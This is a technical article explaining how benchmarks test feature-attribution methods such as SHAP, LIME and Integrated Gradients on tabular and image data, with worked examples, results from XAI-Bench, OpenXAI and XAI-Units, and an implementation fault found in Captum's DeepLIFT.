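# Benchmarks for stress-testing explanation methods on images, time series and tabular data

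## What explanation methods produce and what a benchmark can compare it with

Machine-learning models turn inputs into predictions, such as a photograph into the label "wolf" or a loan application into a risk score. Deep neural networks and large collections of decision trees do this through so many interacting steps that nobody can find the reason for a single prediction by inspecting the model. An attribution method (or explainer) partly makes up for this by giving each feature of the input a score for its part in one prediction. The full set of scores is the attribution. Developers use attributions to find faults in a model, auditors use them to check whether a credit model uses an applicant's sex, and doctors use them to see which part of a scan led to a model's diagnosis.

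Dozens of attribution methods exist, and they often give different scores for the same prediction. Benchmarks are standard tests meant to show which scores can be trusted. Testing an explanation is harder than testing the model itself. We can count how often a classifier correctly labels a photograph of a wolf as "wolf", but photographs don't come with a list of how much each pixel mattered to a particular neural network.

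### Attributions on images, time series and table rows

*A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) uses one notation for images, time series and tabular data. An input is a list of D numbers, x = (x₁, …, x_D), where D is the number of pixels in a black-and-white image, time steps in a series or columns in a table row. The attribution is a list of the same length, e = (e₁, …, e_D), which software usually draws as a heatmap over the image, a coloured band along the series or a bar chart for the row.

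A single pixel or time step means little by itself, so many methods score groups, such as patches of similar neighbouring pixels (superpixels), windows of consecutive time steps or sets of columns. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) scored the superpixels of a picture that Google's Inception network had labelled "electric guitar" (probability 0.32), "acoustic guitar" (0.24) and "Labrador" (0.21). Each label got its own heatmap, because an attribution concerns one output of the model. The heatmap for "electric guitar" highlighted the fretboard, which helps explain why the network mistook an acoustic guitar for an electric one.

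### Five ways to score a feature

Below, f(x) is the model's output for input x. For a classifier, it is the score of one class. The baseline x′ is a reference input, such as all zeros or a black image, that a method compares with x to measure a feature's contribution.

The simplest score is the gradient, eᵢ = ∂f/∂xᵢ, which is the rate at which the output changes when feature i changes slightly and the other features stay fixed. It requires a model with a usable gradient, which rules out decision trees. Two variants are gradient × input, which multiplies the gradient by the feature's value, and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input.

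Single-feature removal sets one feature to its baseline value and records the drop in the model's output: eᵢ = f(x) − f(x with xᵢ replaced by x′ᵢ). On images, researchers cover one patch at a time and call the method occlusion.

Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a group's winnings among its players. Here the players are features, and v(S) is the model's output when only the features in the set S are present. With n features, the score is

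φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i added) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. In words: add the features one at a time, in every possible order, and average the change in output at the step where feature i comes in. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, made this the basis of SHAP, now among the most popular explainers. They proved that only Shapley values combine three properties. The scores plus a constant add up to f(x); an absent feature scores zero; and if a change to the model makes a feature's contribution larger or leaves it the same, whatever the other features do, its score does not fall.

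The proof takes v as fixed, but most models cannot run with an input missing, so someone has to define "absent". An absent feature can take its baseline value, a value drawn from the data at large, or a value that is likely given the features still present. Sarpong and Commey (2026) point out in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the last two options agree only when the features are statistically independent. Computing the sum exactly requires evaluating 2ⁿ feature sets, so in practice software estimates it. KernelSHAP, Lundberg and Lee's general-purpose version, uses a weighted linear regression.

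Integrated Gradients, from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input and adds up the slopes on the way:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

The scores sum to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. Between 20 and 300 gradient calculations are enough to approximate the integral.

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), introduced by Ribeiro and colleagues, switches off random subsets of an input x's patches, words or columns. It runs the model f on each altered copy z and fits a simple model g, usually a linear one, to the outputs. The fit minimises Σ π(z)(f(z) − g(z))² plus a penalty for complexity. The weight π(z) = exp(−D(x,z)²/σ²) shrinks as the distance D between the copy and the original grows. The coefficients of g are the scores.

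### One prediction, two answers

When x₁ and x₂ are each either 0 or 1, the function f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂ is a logical OR, so it equals 1 if at least one feature is 1. It could represent a model that flags a patient if either of two laboratory tests is positive. The input here is (1,1), a patient for whom both tests are positive, and the baseline is (0,0).

The gradient for x₁ is 1 − x₂, which is 0 at (1,1). Removing x₁ gives f(1,1) − f(0,1) = 1 − 1 = 0. By symmetry, x₂ also scores 0 under both methods. The Shapley value averages over the two orders in which the features can be added. If x₁ is added first, the output rises from 0 to 1; if it is added second, the output is already 1, so the average change is 1/2. Integrated Gradients follows the path (α, α), where the gradient for x₁ is 1 − α, and integrating this from 0 to 1 also gives 1/2.

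| Method | Scores for (x₁, x₂) | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (0, 0) | Effect of a tiny change at the input |
| Single-feature removal | (0, 0) | Effect of losing one feature while the other stays |
| Shapley values | (1/2, 1/2) | Share of the rise from 0 to 1, averaged over orders |
| Integrated Gradients | (1/2, 1/2) | Share of the rise from 0 to 1, along a straight line |

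All of these calculations are correct. If the patient's doctor wants to know whether the alarm would have gone off without the first test, the answer is yes, and the right score is 0. If she wants to divide responsibility for the alarm between the tests, the natural split is half each. The true importance of x₁ is undefined until someone chooses which of these questions to answer, and a benchmark that uses either row of answers as its reference will mark the other methods wrong.

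LIME can give each feature a score anywhere between 0 and 1/2, depending on how it weights the copies. Suppose it uses all four on-off combinations once, with no complexity penalty, and a copy with one feature switched off has weight q (so a copy with both off has weight q²). The least-squares fit gives each feature q/(1 + q), which is 1/2 when all copies weigh the same, 0.27 when σ = 1, and close to 0 when the kernel is narrow. The choice of baseline also affects the scores. If the baseline is (0,1), Shapley values and Integrated Gradients also return (0,0), because only x₁ differs from the baseline and changing it alone does not change the output.

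Not everyone considers the two answers equally good. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, use a small network with the same behaviour to argue that gradients and removal fail under saturation, the condition in which a model's output has levelled off and no longer responds to features that pushed it up. Completeness would also exclude (0,0), since the scores would have to sum to 1. But completeness is a chosen requirement, and it is sensible only for someone who wants to divide up the output. Saturation also occurs outside toy functions. *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016) describes it throughout the Inception image network, and for most of the paper's images it set in about a fifth of the way from a black image to the full picture.

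Shapley values and Integrated Gradients can also give different results. For the smaller of two numbers, min(x₁, x₂), at input (1,3) with baseline (0,0), Integrated Gradients attributes the whole output to x₁, while Shapley values split it evenly between x₁ and x₂. Sundararajan and colleagues, who introduced Integrated Gradients, call a preference for either result "somewhat subjective".

### The disagreement problem

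Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) named the practical side of this difficulty in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. They interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work. Of these, 22 almost always ran several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often met conflicting results. The data scientists considered explanations to conflict when the top features differed, were ranked differently or had opposite signs. Hardly anyone minded different numerical values, since 24 of the 25 thought that the numbers from different methods were not comparable.

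The researchers turned these complaints into six measures. Feature agreement, for example, is the share of features common to two top-k lists, and signed rank agreement also requires each shared feature to have the same position and sign in both. They compared six explainers (the gradient, gradient × input, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients, LIME and KernelSHAP) on one set of news texts, one set of photographs and two tabular datasets, but not on time series.

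On COMPAS, a seven-column table about criminal defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of explainers had negative rank correlations on multiple defendants when the model was a neural network. Feature agreement looked better, but it cannot fall below 0.6 here because any two top-five lists drawn from seven features share at least three entries. On images, the result depended on the size of the regions being scored. LIME and KernelSHAP, which both scored superpixels, had a rank correlation of 0.90, while Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels, had one of 0.001.

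On COMPAS, the gradient consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradient × input with Integrated Gradients, but agreement between the two pairs was poor. This may be because the first pair measures slopes and the second measures contributions. For f = 3x₁ + x₂ at (1,10) with a zero baseline, the slopes are (3,1) and the contributions are (3,10), so the two pairs rank the features in opposite orders even though the model is linear and every method computes its quantity exactly.

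In a second study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 participants, about half of them from industry, pairs of explanations for COMPAS predictions and asked which they would rely on when the two conflicted. Participants chose KernelSHAP 66.7% of the time and gradient × input 7.0%. A third of their reasons concerned the method's theory or publication date rather than the explanation shown. Another third concerned which explanation better matched the participant's intuition. Fourteen participants had met disagreement in their own work. Seven of them settled it with personal rules of thumb, such as a favourite algorithm or the package with better documentation, and five had no way to settle it. Only two proposed measuring which explanation was more faithful. The samples are small, and the answers don't show how often the choice did harm, but they do show that practitioners had little guidance.

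Later work has mostly traced the disagreement to its sources. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) show in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* that eight common methods, including all five above, fit a linear model to f and differ only in the region around the input where they fit it and in how they measure the error. They also prove that when f is more complex than the linear model, an explanation that fits well in one region fits badly in some other (a "no free lunch" theorem), so an explanation can be best only for a specified region. *GRANITE* (2026) attributes disagreement to how a method removes features and how it credits interactions between them. In the worked example, the disagreement comes from an interaction, since all four methods in the table return (1,1) if the product x₁x₂ is deleted.

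Attributions can also vary within a single method. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026) describes how they shift with the baseline and the occlusion settings in flood detection from radar images.

Sarpong and Commey conclude that the question of which explanation is correct is usually ill-posed, and *XALIGN* (2026) argues for treating disagreement as a source of insight into the model. Both positions are reasonable when the methods compute what their definitions specify, but an explainer may draw too few samples, or its code may contain a bug. In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) found an implementation discrepancy in a popular attribution library while testing explainers on hand-built models. A benchmark is most clearly useful for such errors, because the definition is settled and the output departs from it.

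### Accuracy, faithfulness, plausibility and reliability

A person who calls an explanation good may mean that it is faithful, plausible or reliable. Faithfulness is how well an explanation reflects what the model actually computed. Plausibility is how well it agrees with what people expect the important features to be. Reliability, or stability, is how little it varies under small changes that should not matter. Accuracy, the share of the model's predictions that match the labels, is often confused with these, but it is a property of the model.

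A classifier can be highly accurate for reasons that nobody would accept. Ribeiro and colleagues trained one to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it classified 94% of held-out posts correctly. LIME showed that it used words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers. This explanation was implausible but apparently faithful, since accuracy dropped to 57.3% on web pages about the same two subjects, which have no such headers.

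Faithful explanations can be most useful when the model is bad. In another experiment, the same researchers deliberately trained a poor classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. Of 27 graduate students, 10 trusted the classifier before seeing explanations, and only 3 did after seeing heatmaps that highlighted the snow. A heatmap highlighting the animal's face would have been more plausible but would have misled them. In *Unifying VXAI*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2026) set out the four combinations of a valid or flawed model with a faithful or unfaithful explanation, and find that judging a heatmap by its looks leads to the right conclusion in only one.

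Models that make the same prediction can also have different explanations. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) reports that, across 20 datasets, pairs of models that made the same prediction differed on at least one of their top three features 76.8% of the time. In census data, an applicant's sex could be among the top three for a logistic regression but not for a tree-based model. Each explanation may be faithful to its own model, and the result of an audit would depend on the model examined.

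Reliability is the easiest of the four to fake. An explainer that returns the same scores for every input has zero drift, which is the average distance between an explanation and the explanation after a small change, but it carries no information about the model. Such deliberately uninformative explainers, whether constant or random, are called null explainers. Conversely, an explanation can be correct but unstable. In an example from Shrikumar and colleagues, a model outputs 0 until x reaches 10, and then the output rises by one for each further unit of x. The gradient gives the correct slope on both sides of 10, but it jumps from 0 just below 10 to 1 just above it, although the output barely changes.

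Even a faithful explanation of one prediction may reveal little about how the model behaves on other inputs. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) argues that common local explanations add nothing to what the prediction already reveals about the model, unless the reader can assume that the model is simple or robust.

### Four yardsticks and the parts of a benchmark

Since real models do not come with correct scores, benchmark designers compare explanations with one of four substitutes.

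Benchmark designers can build the data or the model so that they know which features matter. The features that determine the answer in the data (data-level ground truth) need not be the ones the trained model uses (model-level ground truth), so the two support different conclusions. Designers can also remove features from real inputs in order of their scores and check that the output changes most when the top-scoring ones are removed. They can ask people to mark the important regions and measure the overlap with the explanation, which tests plausibility. Or they can alter the input slightly and measure how much the explanation changes, which tests reliability and needs no correct answer.

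Sundararajan and colleagues raised objections to two of these in 2017 that still stand. Scrambling a photograph's pixels may produce an out-of-distribution input, unlike anything the model saw in training, and the model's score may fall for that reason alone. A box drawn around an object leaves out the background, which the model may also use. They wrote that no empirical test they could think of separated the effects of altered data, faults in the model and faults in the explanation method, so they turned to axioms instead. Planted answers are largely an attempt to avoid this problem by making the model's behaviour known in advance.

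Whatever the yardstick, a benchmark has six parts. An early test by Ribeiro and colleagues shows all of them at a small scale.

| Part | In the test by Ribeiro and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Data | 2,000 book reviews, 400 of them for testing (and as many DVD reviews) |
| Model | A logistic regression and a decision tree, each limited to ten words per prediction |
| Explainers | LIME, a gradient-based method, and greedy removal of one word after another |
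| Reference | The words that the model really used |
| Metric | Recall: the share of those words that the explanation contains |
| Controls | An explanation made of ten randomly chosen words |

Each part can be chosen in different ways. For the metric alone, Dembinsky and colleagues sorted the proposals in 362 publications into 41 groups. In the book-review test, LIME recovered more than 90% of the words on both models. Greedy removal was comparable to the gradient-based method on the logistic regression but much worse on the decision tree, because removing one word often left the tree's prediction unchanged. Similarly, with the OR function, a reference that lists every feature the model used would include both x₁ and x₂, but removing either one alone would identify neither.

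## Tabular data with a known answer

Tables are the easiest kind of data in which to plant a known answer. A designer can compute the label from a formula that uses only some of the columns, then use the formula to derive an answer key, the scores that a correct explanation should return. But explanations describe a model, and a model trained on the table may not have learned the formula. Before Miró-Nicolau and colleagues proposed their intervention-based test in 2026, designers had mainly handled this possible mismatch in four ways: ignoring it, computing the key from the trained model, choosing data meant to prevent it, or building the model by hand.

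### Labels from a known function

In 2011, Cortez and Embrechts, in *Opening Black Box Data Mining Models Using Sensitivity Analysis*, generated tables with 1,000 rows and three inputs, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean 500 and standard deviation 125. They used two formulas for the label:

y = 0.7 sin(πx₁/2000) + 0.3 sin(πx₂/2000)

y = sin(πx₁/2000) × (0.15 sin(πx₂/250) + 1)

In both, x₁ is meant to have around 70% of the influence, x₂ comes second and x₃ has no effect.

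They trained neural networks on these tables and applied sensitivity analysis. This method varies one input over six evenly spaced values while holding the others at their averages, and records the model's responses ŷ₁, …, ŷ₆. Three measures summarise the responses: the range, max(ŷ) − min(ŷ); the gradient, the average of |ŷⱼ − ŷⱼ₋₁|; and the variance. Dividing an input's measure by the total over all inputs gives its share in per cent. These shares describe the whole model rather than a single prediction.

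A method passed if it gave x₁ a larger share than x₂ and gave x₃ exactly zero. The method that moved one input at a time passed only when the network predicted a number. A new version that moved all three inputs together also passed on most classification tasks, but failed in four cases where the network returned only class labels. The range and the gradient came close to the planted shares, while the variance exaggerated the share of x₁ because it squares 0.7 and 0.3, giving a ratio of about 84 to 16.

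In *Using sensitivity analysis and visualization techniques to open black box data mining* (2013), Cortez and Embrechts extended the test to five sensitivity methods, four measures, four kinds of model and ten synthetic tasks. RDocumentation, a site with manuals for R software, gives the planted shares for one of these tasks as 55%, 27%, 18% and 0%.

Such percentages depend on how influence is measured. In the second formula above, let one input run from 0 to 1,000 while the other stays at 500. Measured by the range of the output, x₁ has 82% of the influence, because x₂ changes the output only slightly. But the output goes through two full cycles as x₂ varies, and if we add up every rise and fall, x₁ has only 54%. x₁ ranks above x₂ either way, and the 2011 test checked this ranking and the zero for x₃.

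### When the model uses a copy

An answer key taken from the formula that generated the data is data-level ground truth. It is a fair standard for an explainer only if the model has learned to use the same features as the formula. According to a survey page by DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, the central assumption of such comparisons is that a model that predicts accurately uses the intended features. This assumption can fail when the data include a near copy of a feature, because the model can use the copy instead and still predict accurately.

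Suppose x₁ is an applicant's income, rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A second column contains the same income from another source, with an independent error of standard deviation 0.1, so x₂ = x₁ + error. The columns have a correlation of 0.995. The label is y = x₁, and the trained model happens to be f = x₂. Its mean squared error is 0.01, so it accounts for 99% of the variation in the label.

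For an applicant with x₁ = 2.0 and x₂ = 2.1, the model outputs 2.1, and changing x₁ has no effect. With a baseline of (0, 0), the faithful attribution is therefore (0, 2.1). The data-level key is (2.0, 0), so the benchmark marks the faithful explanation wrong. An explainer that returned (2.1, 0) would get nearly full marks, even though it attributes the whole output to a feature that doesn't affect it.

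With noise-free labels and plenty of data, training would probably settle on x₁, since it predicts slightly better. But if the labels contain random noise with variance 1, the expected squared error is 1.00 for x₁ and 1.01 for x₂, and the difference takes about 1,600 test rows to reach two standard errors. Many training procedures also penalise large weights, which favours a model close to 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂. The faithful answer for that model is (1.0, 1.05), which matches neither of the other two models' answers.

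The DFKI page mentions a recommendation to evaluate explanations only where the model's prediction is correct and confident. This helps when the model has learned little, but not when one feature is a copy of another, because a model that uses the copy x₂ is almost always right.

### Known distributions and exact Shapley values

Liu, Khandagale and colleagues (2021), in *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning*, computed their main key from the trained model. Their library, XAI-Bench, fixes the distribution of the inputs, and this allows it to calculate Shapley values under one particular definition of an absent feature. The value of a feature set S is the model's average output over all inputs that share the known features:

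v(S) = E[ f(x′) | x′ᵢ = xᵢ for every i in S ].

In a real table, few or no rows share a given combination of values, so this average is a rough estimate. If the inputs follow a multivariate normal distribution, it is not. Split the features into a group 1 that is absent and a group 2 with known values x₂*. Then group 1 is again normal, with

mean μ₁ + Σ₁₂Σ₂₂⁻¹(x₂* − μ₂) and covariance Σ₁₁ − Σ₁₂Σ₂₂⁻¹Σ₂₁,

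where μ holds the means and Σ the covariances. (The paper prints a plus sign in the second expression, where the standard formula has a minus.) The library can draw as many samples from this distribution as it needs and run the model on them. It does the same for mixtures of normal distributions and for multinomial counts. Exact calculation still needs every feature set, so the method suits only narrow tables.

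In most experiments, every pair of features has the same correlation ρ, which the user can set from 0 to almost 1. The label is usually a sum of functions of single features, such as a weighted sum, a set of step functions, or a mix of absolute values, cosines and exponentials.

GT-Shapley is the Pearson correlation between an explainer's scores and the Shapley values defined above. XAI-Bench also has a "faithfulness" metric, which is narrower than the usual meaning of the word. It correlates the scores with |E[f(x′) | all features except i] − f(x)|, the change in output when feature i alone becomes unknown.

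In the 2021 results for a neural network with ρ = 0.5, SHAPR, a variant of SHAP that accounts for dependence between features, scored highest on GT-Shapley, with a correlation of 0.930. Ordinary SHAP reached 0.810, LIME 0.711 and random scores 0.004. Monotonicity checks whether features change the output in the order of their ranking. The greedy method breakDown scored highest on this metric with 0.562, after coming last on GT-Shapley with −0.127. Random scores reached 0.525 on monotonicity, so the metric hardly separated even the best method from random scores.

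On a simulated version of a wine-ratings dataset, SHAPR again had the best GT-Shapley score, 0.945. But when Liu and colleagues removed the features that each explainer ranked highest and retrained the model, SHAPR got 0.549, worse than the 0.698 for random feature scores.

SHAPR leads on GT-Shapley partly because it estimates the same conditional averages that the answer key uses, while ordinary SHAP treats features as independent. The difference grows as features become more correlated. On linear labels, most explainers scored above 0.9 on the "faithfulness" metric at ρ = 0, but LIME's score fell by as much as 90% at ρ = 0.99.

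Under the conditional definition, one of the two incomes can get credit just because it is a copy of the other. If the model is f = x₁ and only x₂ is known, the best guess of the output is 2.1/1.01 = 2.08, so x₂ gets credit even though the model does not use it.

| For the applicant with x₁ = 2.0, x₂ = 2.1 | Model f = x₁ | Model f = x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Data-level key | (2.0, 0) | (2.0, 0) |
| Shapley values, features treated as independent | (2.0, 0) | (0, 2.1) |
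| Conditional Shapley values | (0.96, 1.04) | (1.00, 1.10) |

The last row is nearly the same for both models, so an auditor cannot tell from it which column the model uses, even though the values are computed correctly from the trained model. Liu and colleagues know about this trade-off, and their library also offers the version that treats features as independent. They recommend that version for explaining why a model refused a loan, and the conditional one for studying which genes drive the response to a drug.

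### Clusters with local feature weights

Agarwal, Ley and colleagues (2022), in *OpenXAI*, tried to choose data on which the label formula and the trained model must agree. They describe a version of the copy problem in which the label depends on features A and B but the model uses the correlated features C and D, and they argue that XAI-Bench is vulnerable to it. Any answer key taken from the label formula has this weakness. The criticism applies less well to GT-Shapley, which uses the trained model's outputs, although the table above shows that the conditional version has trouble with copies for another reason.

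The SynthGauss generator produces clusters of rows, with ten clusters and 20 features by default. Within a cluster, the features are independent and have a standard deviation of 1. The cluster centres lie 6 units from the origin along different axes. Each cluster k has a weight vector wₖ with entries between −1 and 1, and a mask mₖ whose entries are each one with probability 0.25 and zero otherwise. The label of a row x in cluster k is a function, such as a sigmoid, of the weighted sum Σⱼ mₖⱼwₖⱼxⱼ. The mask marks which features affect the label, five per cluster on average, and is the answer key for every row in that cluster.

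A theorem is supposed to guarantee that this key also holds for the model. If the features are independent, the clusters are well separated, and each cluster has a unique set of relevant features in a clear order of importance, then the most accurate model uses the same top features as the label formula in every cluster. The proof is by contradiction. If the most accurate model used other features, or the right ones in another order, one could construct a more accurate model with the correct features.

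Lee and colleagues, who created XAI-Units, object that the guarantee covers only the most accurate model possible, while real training produces imperfect ones. The main text of *OpenXAI* does overstate the theorem by extending the guarantee to "any accurate model". On the synthetic table, OpenXAI's logistic regression was 82% accurate and its neural network 90%. Neither has been shown to be the highest accuracy possible, and a logistic regression has only one set of weights for all ten clusters.

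The theorem's proof also relies on an unproven claim that the rival model would be more accurate. Accuracy depends only on which side of a threshold the output falls. For example, suppose the label is 1 whenever a weighted sum s is positive. A model that outputs s × exp(x₃) classifies every row correctly, even though its output depends on x₃, which plays no part in the label.

SynthGauss also doesn't quite meet the first condition. Its features are independent within a cluster but not across the whole table, because a row with a value near 6 in one of the columns that separate the clusters rarely has one in another. An accurate model has to use these columns to apply the right weights, whether or not the mask includes them. A removal method that sets one of them to zero takes the row out of its cluster. The resulting change in output is a real property of the model, but scoring against the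 mask may count it as an error.

The masks have little effect on the published results, because Agarwal and colleagues scored explanations against the coefficients of the trained logistic regression. They used the top-k agreement measures of Krishna and colleagues, averaged over all values of k. This answer key comes from the model itself, so copied features cannot make it wrong. But using the coefficients as the key determines in advance which explanation methods will score best.

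The gradient of a logistic regression is f(1 − f) times its coefficients, so it ranks features exactly as the coefficients do. On the synthetic table, the gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients all had a perfect feature agreement of 1.000. OpenXAI ran Integrated Gradients without its final multiplication by the input, so it also measured slopes. LIME reached 0.822, gradient × input 0.555 and SHAP 0.544, while random scores got 0.155. Gradient × input and SHAP measure contributions, not slopes, so feature agreement is a poor test of whether they computed those contributions correctly. For neural networks, which have no such coefficients, OpenXAI relies on removal tests.

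### Models built by hand

The remaining option is to use classifiers that don't need training. *Evaluating Local Explanation Methods on Ground Truth* (Guidotti, 2021) generates synthetic classifiers whose reasons for each decision are known by construction. For example, if a classifier is the rule "approve if income is above 30 and debt below 10", we know that it uses the income column itself and not a copy of it.

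XAI-Units applies the idea to neural networks, using tests modelled on unit tests in software engineering, which each check one small behaviour. Lee and colleagues set the weights of small networks by hand so that each network shows one kind of behaviour, and they paired each network with synthetic data. Most of the tests have ten input features. For comparison, they trained ordinary networks with three hidden layers on the same data. Every test used 1,000 rows and five random repetitions.

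They tested seven explainers as implemented in Captum, a widely used attribution library. Besides methods described earlier, these include DeepLIFT and Shapley value sampling. DeepLIFT, designed by Shrikumar and colleagues, passes differences from a baseline back through the network layer by layer. Shapley value sampling averages over randomly chosen orders of the features. LIME appears twice, once with an ordinary linear fit and once with a penalised one (lasso). Where a numerical key exists, the metric is the mean squared error between the scores and the key, so lower is better.

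The simplest network computes a weighted sum, Σ wᵢxᵢ. The correct attribution for each feature is the drop in output when that feature is set to zero, which is wᵢxᵢ. This was the easiest of the tests, and six of the explainers had an error of 0.000, while the penalised LIME had 0.005.

| Error on hand-built / trained network | Cancellation | Interaction | Zero values | Irrelevant features | Logical OR |
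|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT | 0.175 / 0.061 | 0.000 / 0.089 | 0.000 / 0.351 | 62.9 / 0.002 | 0.000 / 0.033 |
| Gradient × input | 0.175 / 0.108 | 0.000 / 0.124 | 11.9 / 0.953 | 0.000 / 0.005 | 3.287 / 0.066 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.175 / 0.060 | 0.000 / 0.084 | 0.000 / 0.345 | 0.000 / 0.006 | 0.000 / 0.034 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.055 / 0.068 | 0.073 / 0.074 | 0.000 / 0.218 | 0.000 / 0.001 | 0.010 / 0.034 |
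| KernelSHAP | 0.470 / 0.574 | 0.128 / 0.131 | 0.000 / 0.301 | 0.000 / 0.007 | 0.352 / 0.180 |
| LIME (linear) | 0.179 / 0.253 | 0.099 / 0.104 | 0.000 / 0.247 | 0.000 / 0.004 | 0.064 / 0.063 |

**Cancellation.** Each ordinary feature x has a partner c that can cancel its effect, just as a normal temperature is no longer reassuring if the patient has taken a fever-reducing drug. Suppose x would add 3 to the output, but c is active and cancels this. The correct scores come from removing c first, which raises the output from 0 to 3, and then removing x, which lowers it back to 0, so x scores 3 and c scores −3. The three gradient-based methods in the table gave both features zero, because the hidden unit switches off when c cancels x, and its gradient is then zero.

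Exact Shapley values would be 1.5 and −1.5, since they average over both orders of removal. Their squared error would be a quarter of the squared error of two zeros, which is not far from the measured ratio of 0.055 to 0.175. Most of the error of Shapley value sampling therefore seems to come from the key's choice of one order rather than from a mistake in the method.

KernelSHAP estimates the same Shapley values, yet its error was 0.470. Lee and colleagues attribute this to its use of a linear fit on a non-linear model, but a small sample of feature sets seems the likelier cause. KernelSHAP uses Lundberg and Lee's weighted regression, which returns exact Shapley values for any model if it uses every feature set. This test has 20 features, including the ten partners, which makes about a million sets.

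**Interaction.** Here the partner c determines the weight of x, as an applicant's age group might determine how much salary counts in a credit score. Suppose the weight is 1 if c = 0 and 4 if c = 1. With x = 2 and c = 1, the output is 8. This time the key removes x first, which takes the output from 8 to 0, so the correct scores are 8 for x and 0 for c. Removing c first would give 2 for x and 6 for c. Shapley values average the two orders, giving 5 for x and 3 for c.

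The gradient-based methods matched this key perfectly on the hand-built network, but this does not show that they handle interactions better. For the simplest formula with this behaviour, f = (1 + 3c)x, Integrated Gradients also returns 5 and 3. Its perfect score must come from how the hand-built network responds to values of c between 0 and 1, which never occur in the data. On the trained networks the advantage disappeared, with an error of 0.084 against 0.074 for Shapley value sampling.

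**Zero values.** A heart rate of zero is informative, and Lee and colleagues argue that explainers should give such a feature a non-zero score. In this hand-built network, certain features change the output when they equal 0. However, the printed answer key doesn't fit that purpose, because it scores a feature by how much the output changes when the feature is set to zero, so a feature that is already zero always scores zero. Only gradient × input had a large error on this network. The error must have come from features equal to 1, because gradient × input gives any feature equal to 0 a score of 0, which matches the key.

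The discontinuity test uses functions whose slope jumps, such as max(0, x − 100). It has no answer key and measures the largest change in the explanation after a small change in the input. A null explainer that always gives the same explanation would therefore get the best possible score, zero. On the hand-built network, Shapley value sampling changed least (0.825), DeepLIFT, gradient × input and Integrated Gradients all scored 1.896, and the penalised LIME changed most (2.796). On the trained networks, gradient × input scored 96.6 and the linear LIME 55.2, while Shapley value sampling scored 0.999.

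For logical AND and OR, with inputs and outputs of −1 or 1, the answer key divides the change in output equally among the features that would have to flip to produce it. If both inputs of an OR are 1, each gets half the credit. This follows the answer that Shapley values and Integrated Gradients give for the two-test patient.

### The discrepancy in Captum

The test with irrelevant features produced the most useful result. The classifier computes one number per class, called a logit, and turns the logits into probabilities with the softmax function. Some features add the same amount to every logit. Softmax depends only on differences between logits, so these features don't affect the probabilities, and an explanation method should give them a score of zero. The metric is the average squared score the method gives them.

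Every explainer except DeepLIFT had an error of 0.000 on the hand-built network. DeepLIFT's error was 62.9, with a standard deviation of 80.5 across repetitions. Lee and colleagues traced this to a difference between the method's original description and Captum's code. Shrikumar and colleagues recommend explaining the logits and then normalising the scores by subtracting each feature's average contribution across all classes. If an irrelevant feature adds 2 to every logit, its contribution to the chosen class and its average contribution are both 2, so its normalised score is 0. Captum instead normalised the scores when a user explained the probabilities, but not the logits.

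When Lee and colleagues switched to logits without normalisation, the error fell to 0.991. With normalisation, it was 0.000. The original result was wrong under any definition of importance, because the features had no influence. On the trained networks, the same code had an error of only 0.002, so a benchmark without hand-built models would probably have missed the fault.

### What hand-built models cost

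Hand-built networks exposed the fault because they behave in an extreme way, but this also makes them a poor guide to which explainer to use. In the cancellation test, Integrated Gradients had about three times the error of Shapley value sampling on the hand-built network, but slightly less error on the trained ones (0.060 against 0.068). Lee and colleagues suspect that training spreads a cancellation over many hidden units, so that some gradient remains. They acknowledge that results on hand-built networks may not carry over to real ones.

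The trained networks don't settle the question either, because the key still describes the intended function. Their mean squared prediction error was 0.160 on cancellation and 1.100 on zero values. An explainer that described such a network faithfully would be marked wrong where the network departs from the key, so errors of 0.060 and 0.068 don't establish which of two explainers is better. A hand-built network is better for checking an implementation, provided that the key follows the definition the explainer is meant to compute.

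## Images with a known answer

A benchmark for tabular data can assign each column a correct score, but an image has thousands of pixels, and nobody can say in advance how much each one should count. Most image benchmarks therefore use a mask, which marks the region containing the evidence for the label, and measure how much of the attribution falls inside it. A mask is data-level ground truth, so a trained model may use only part of the region, or something outside it. Designers have responded by controlling more of the image and, eventually, the network itself.

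### Mosaics and pasted objects

The design with the least control uses ordinary photographs. Arias-Duart, Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues (2021), in *Focus! Rating XAI Methods and Finding Biases*, arranged four photographs in a two-by-two mosaic. Two show the target class, such as cats, and two show other classes. The explainer has to explain the network's score for "cat", and the Focus score is

Focus = positive attribution on the two target photographs / positive attribution on the whole mosaic.

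Random scores give a Focus of about 0.5, because the target photographs fill half of the mosaic.

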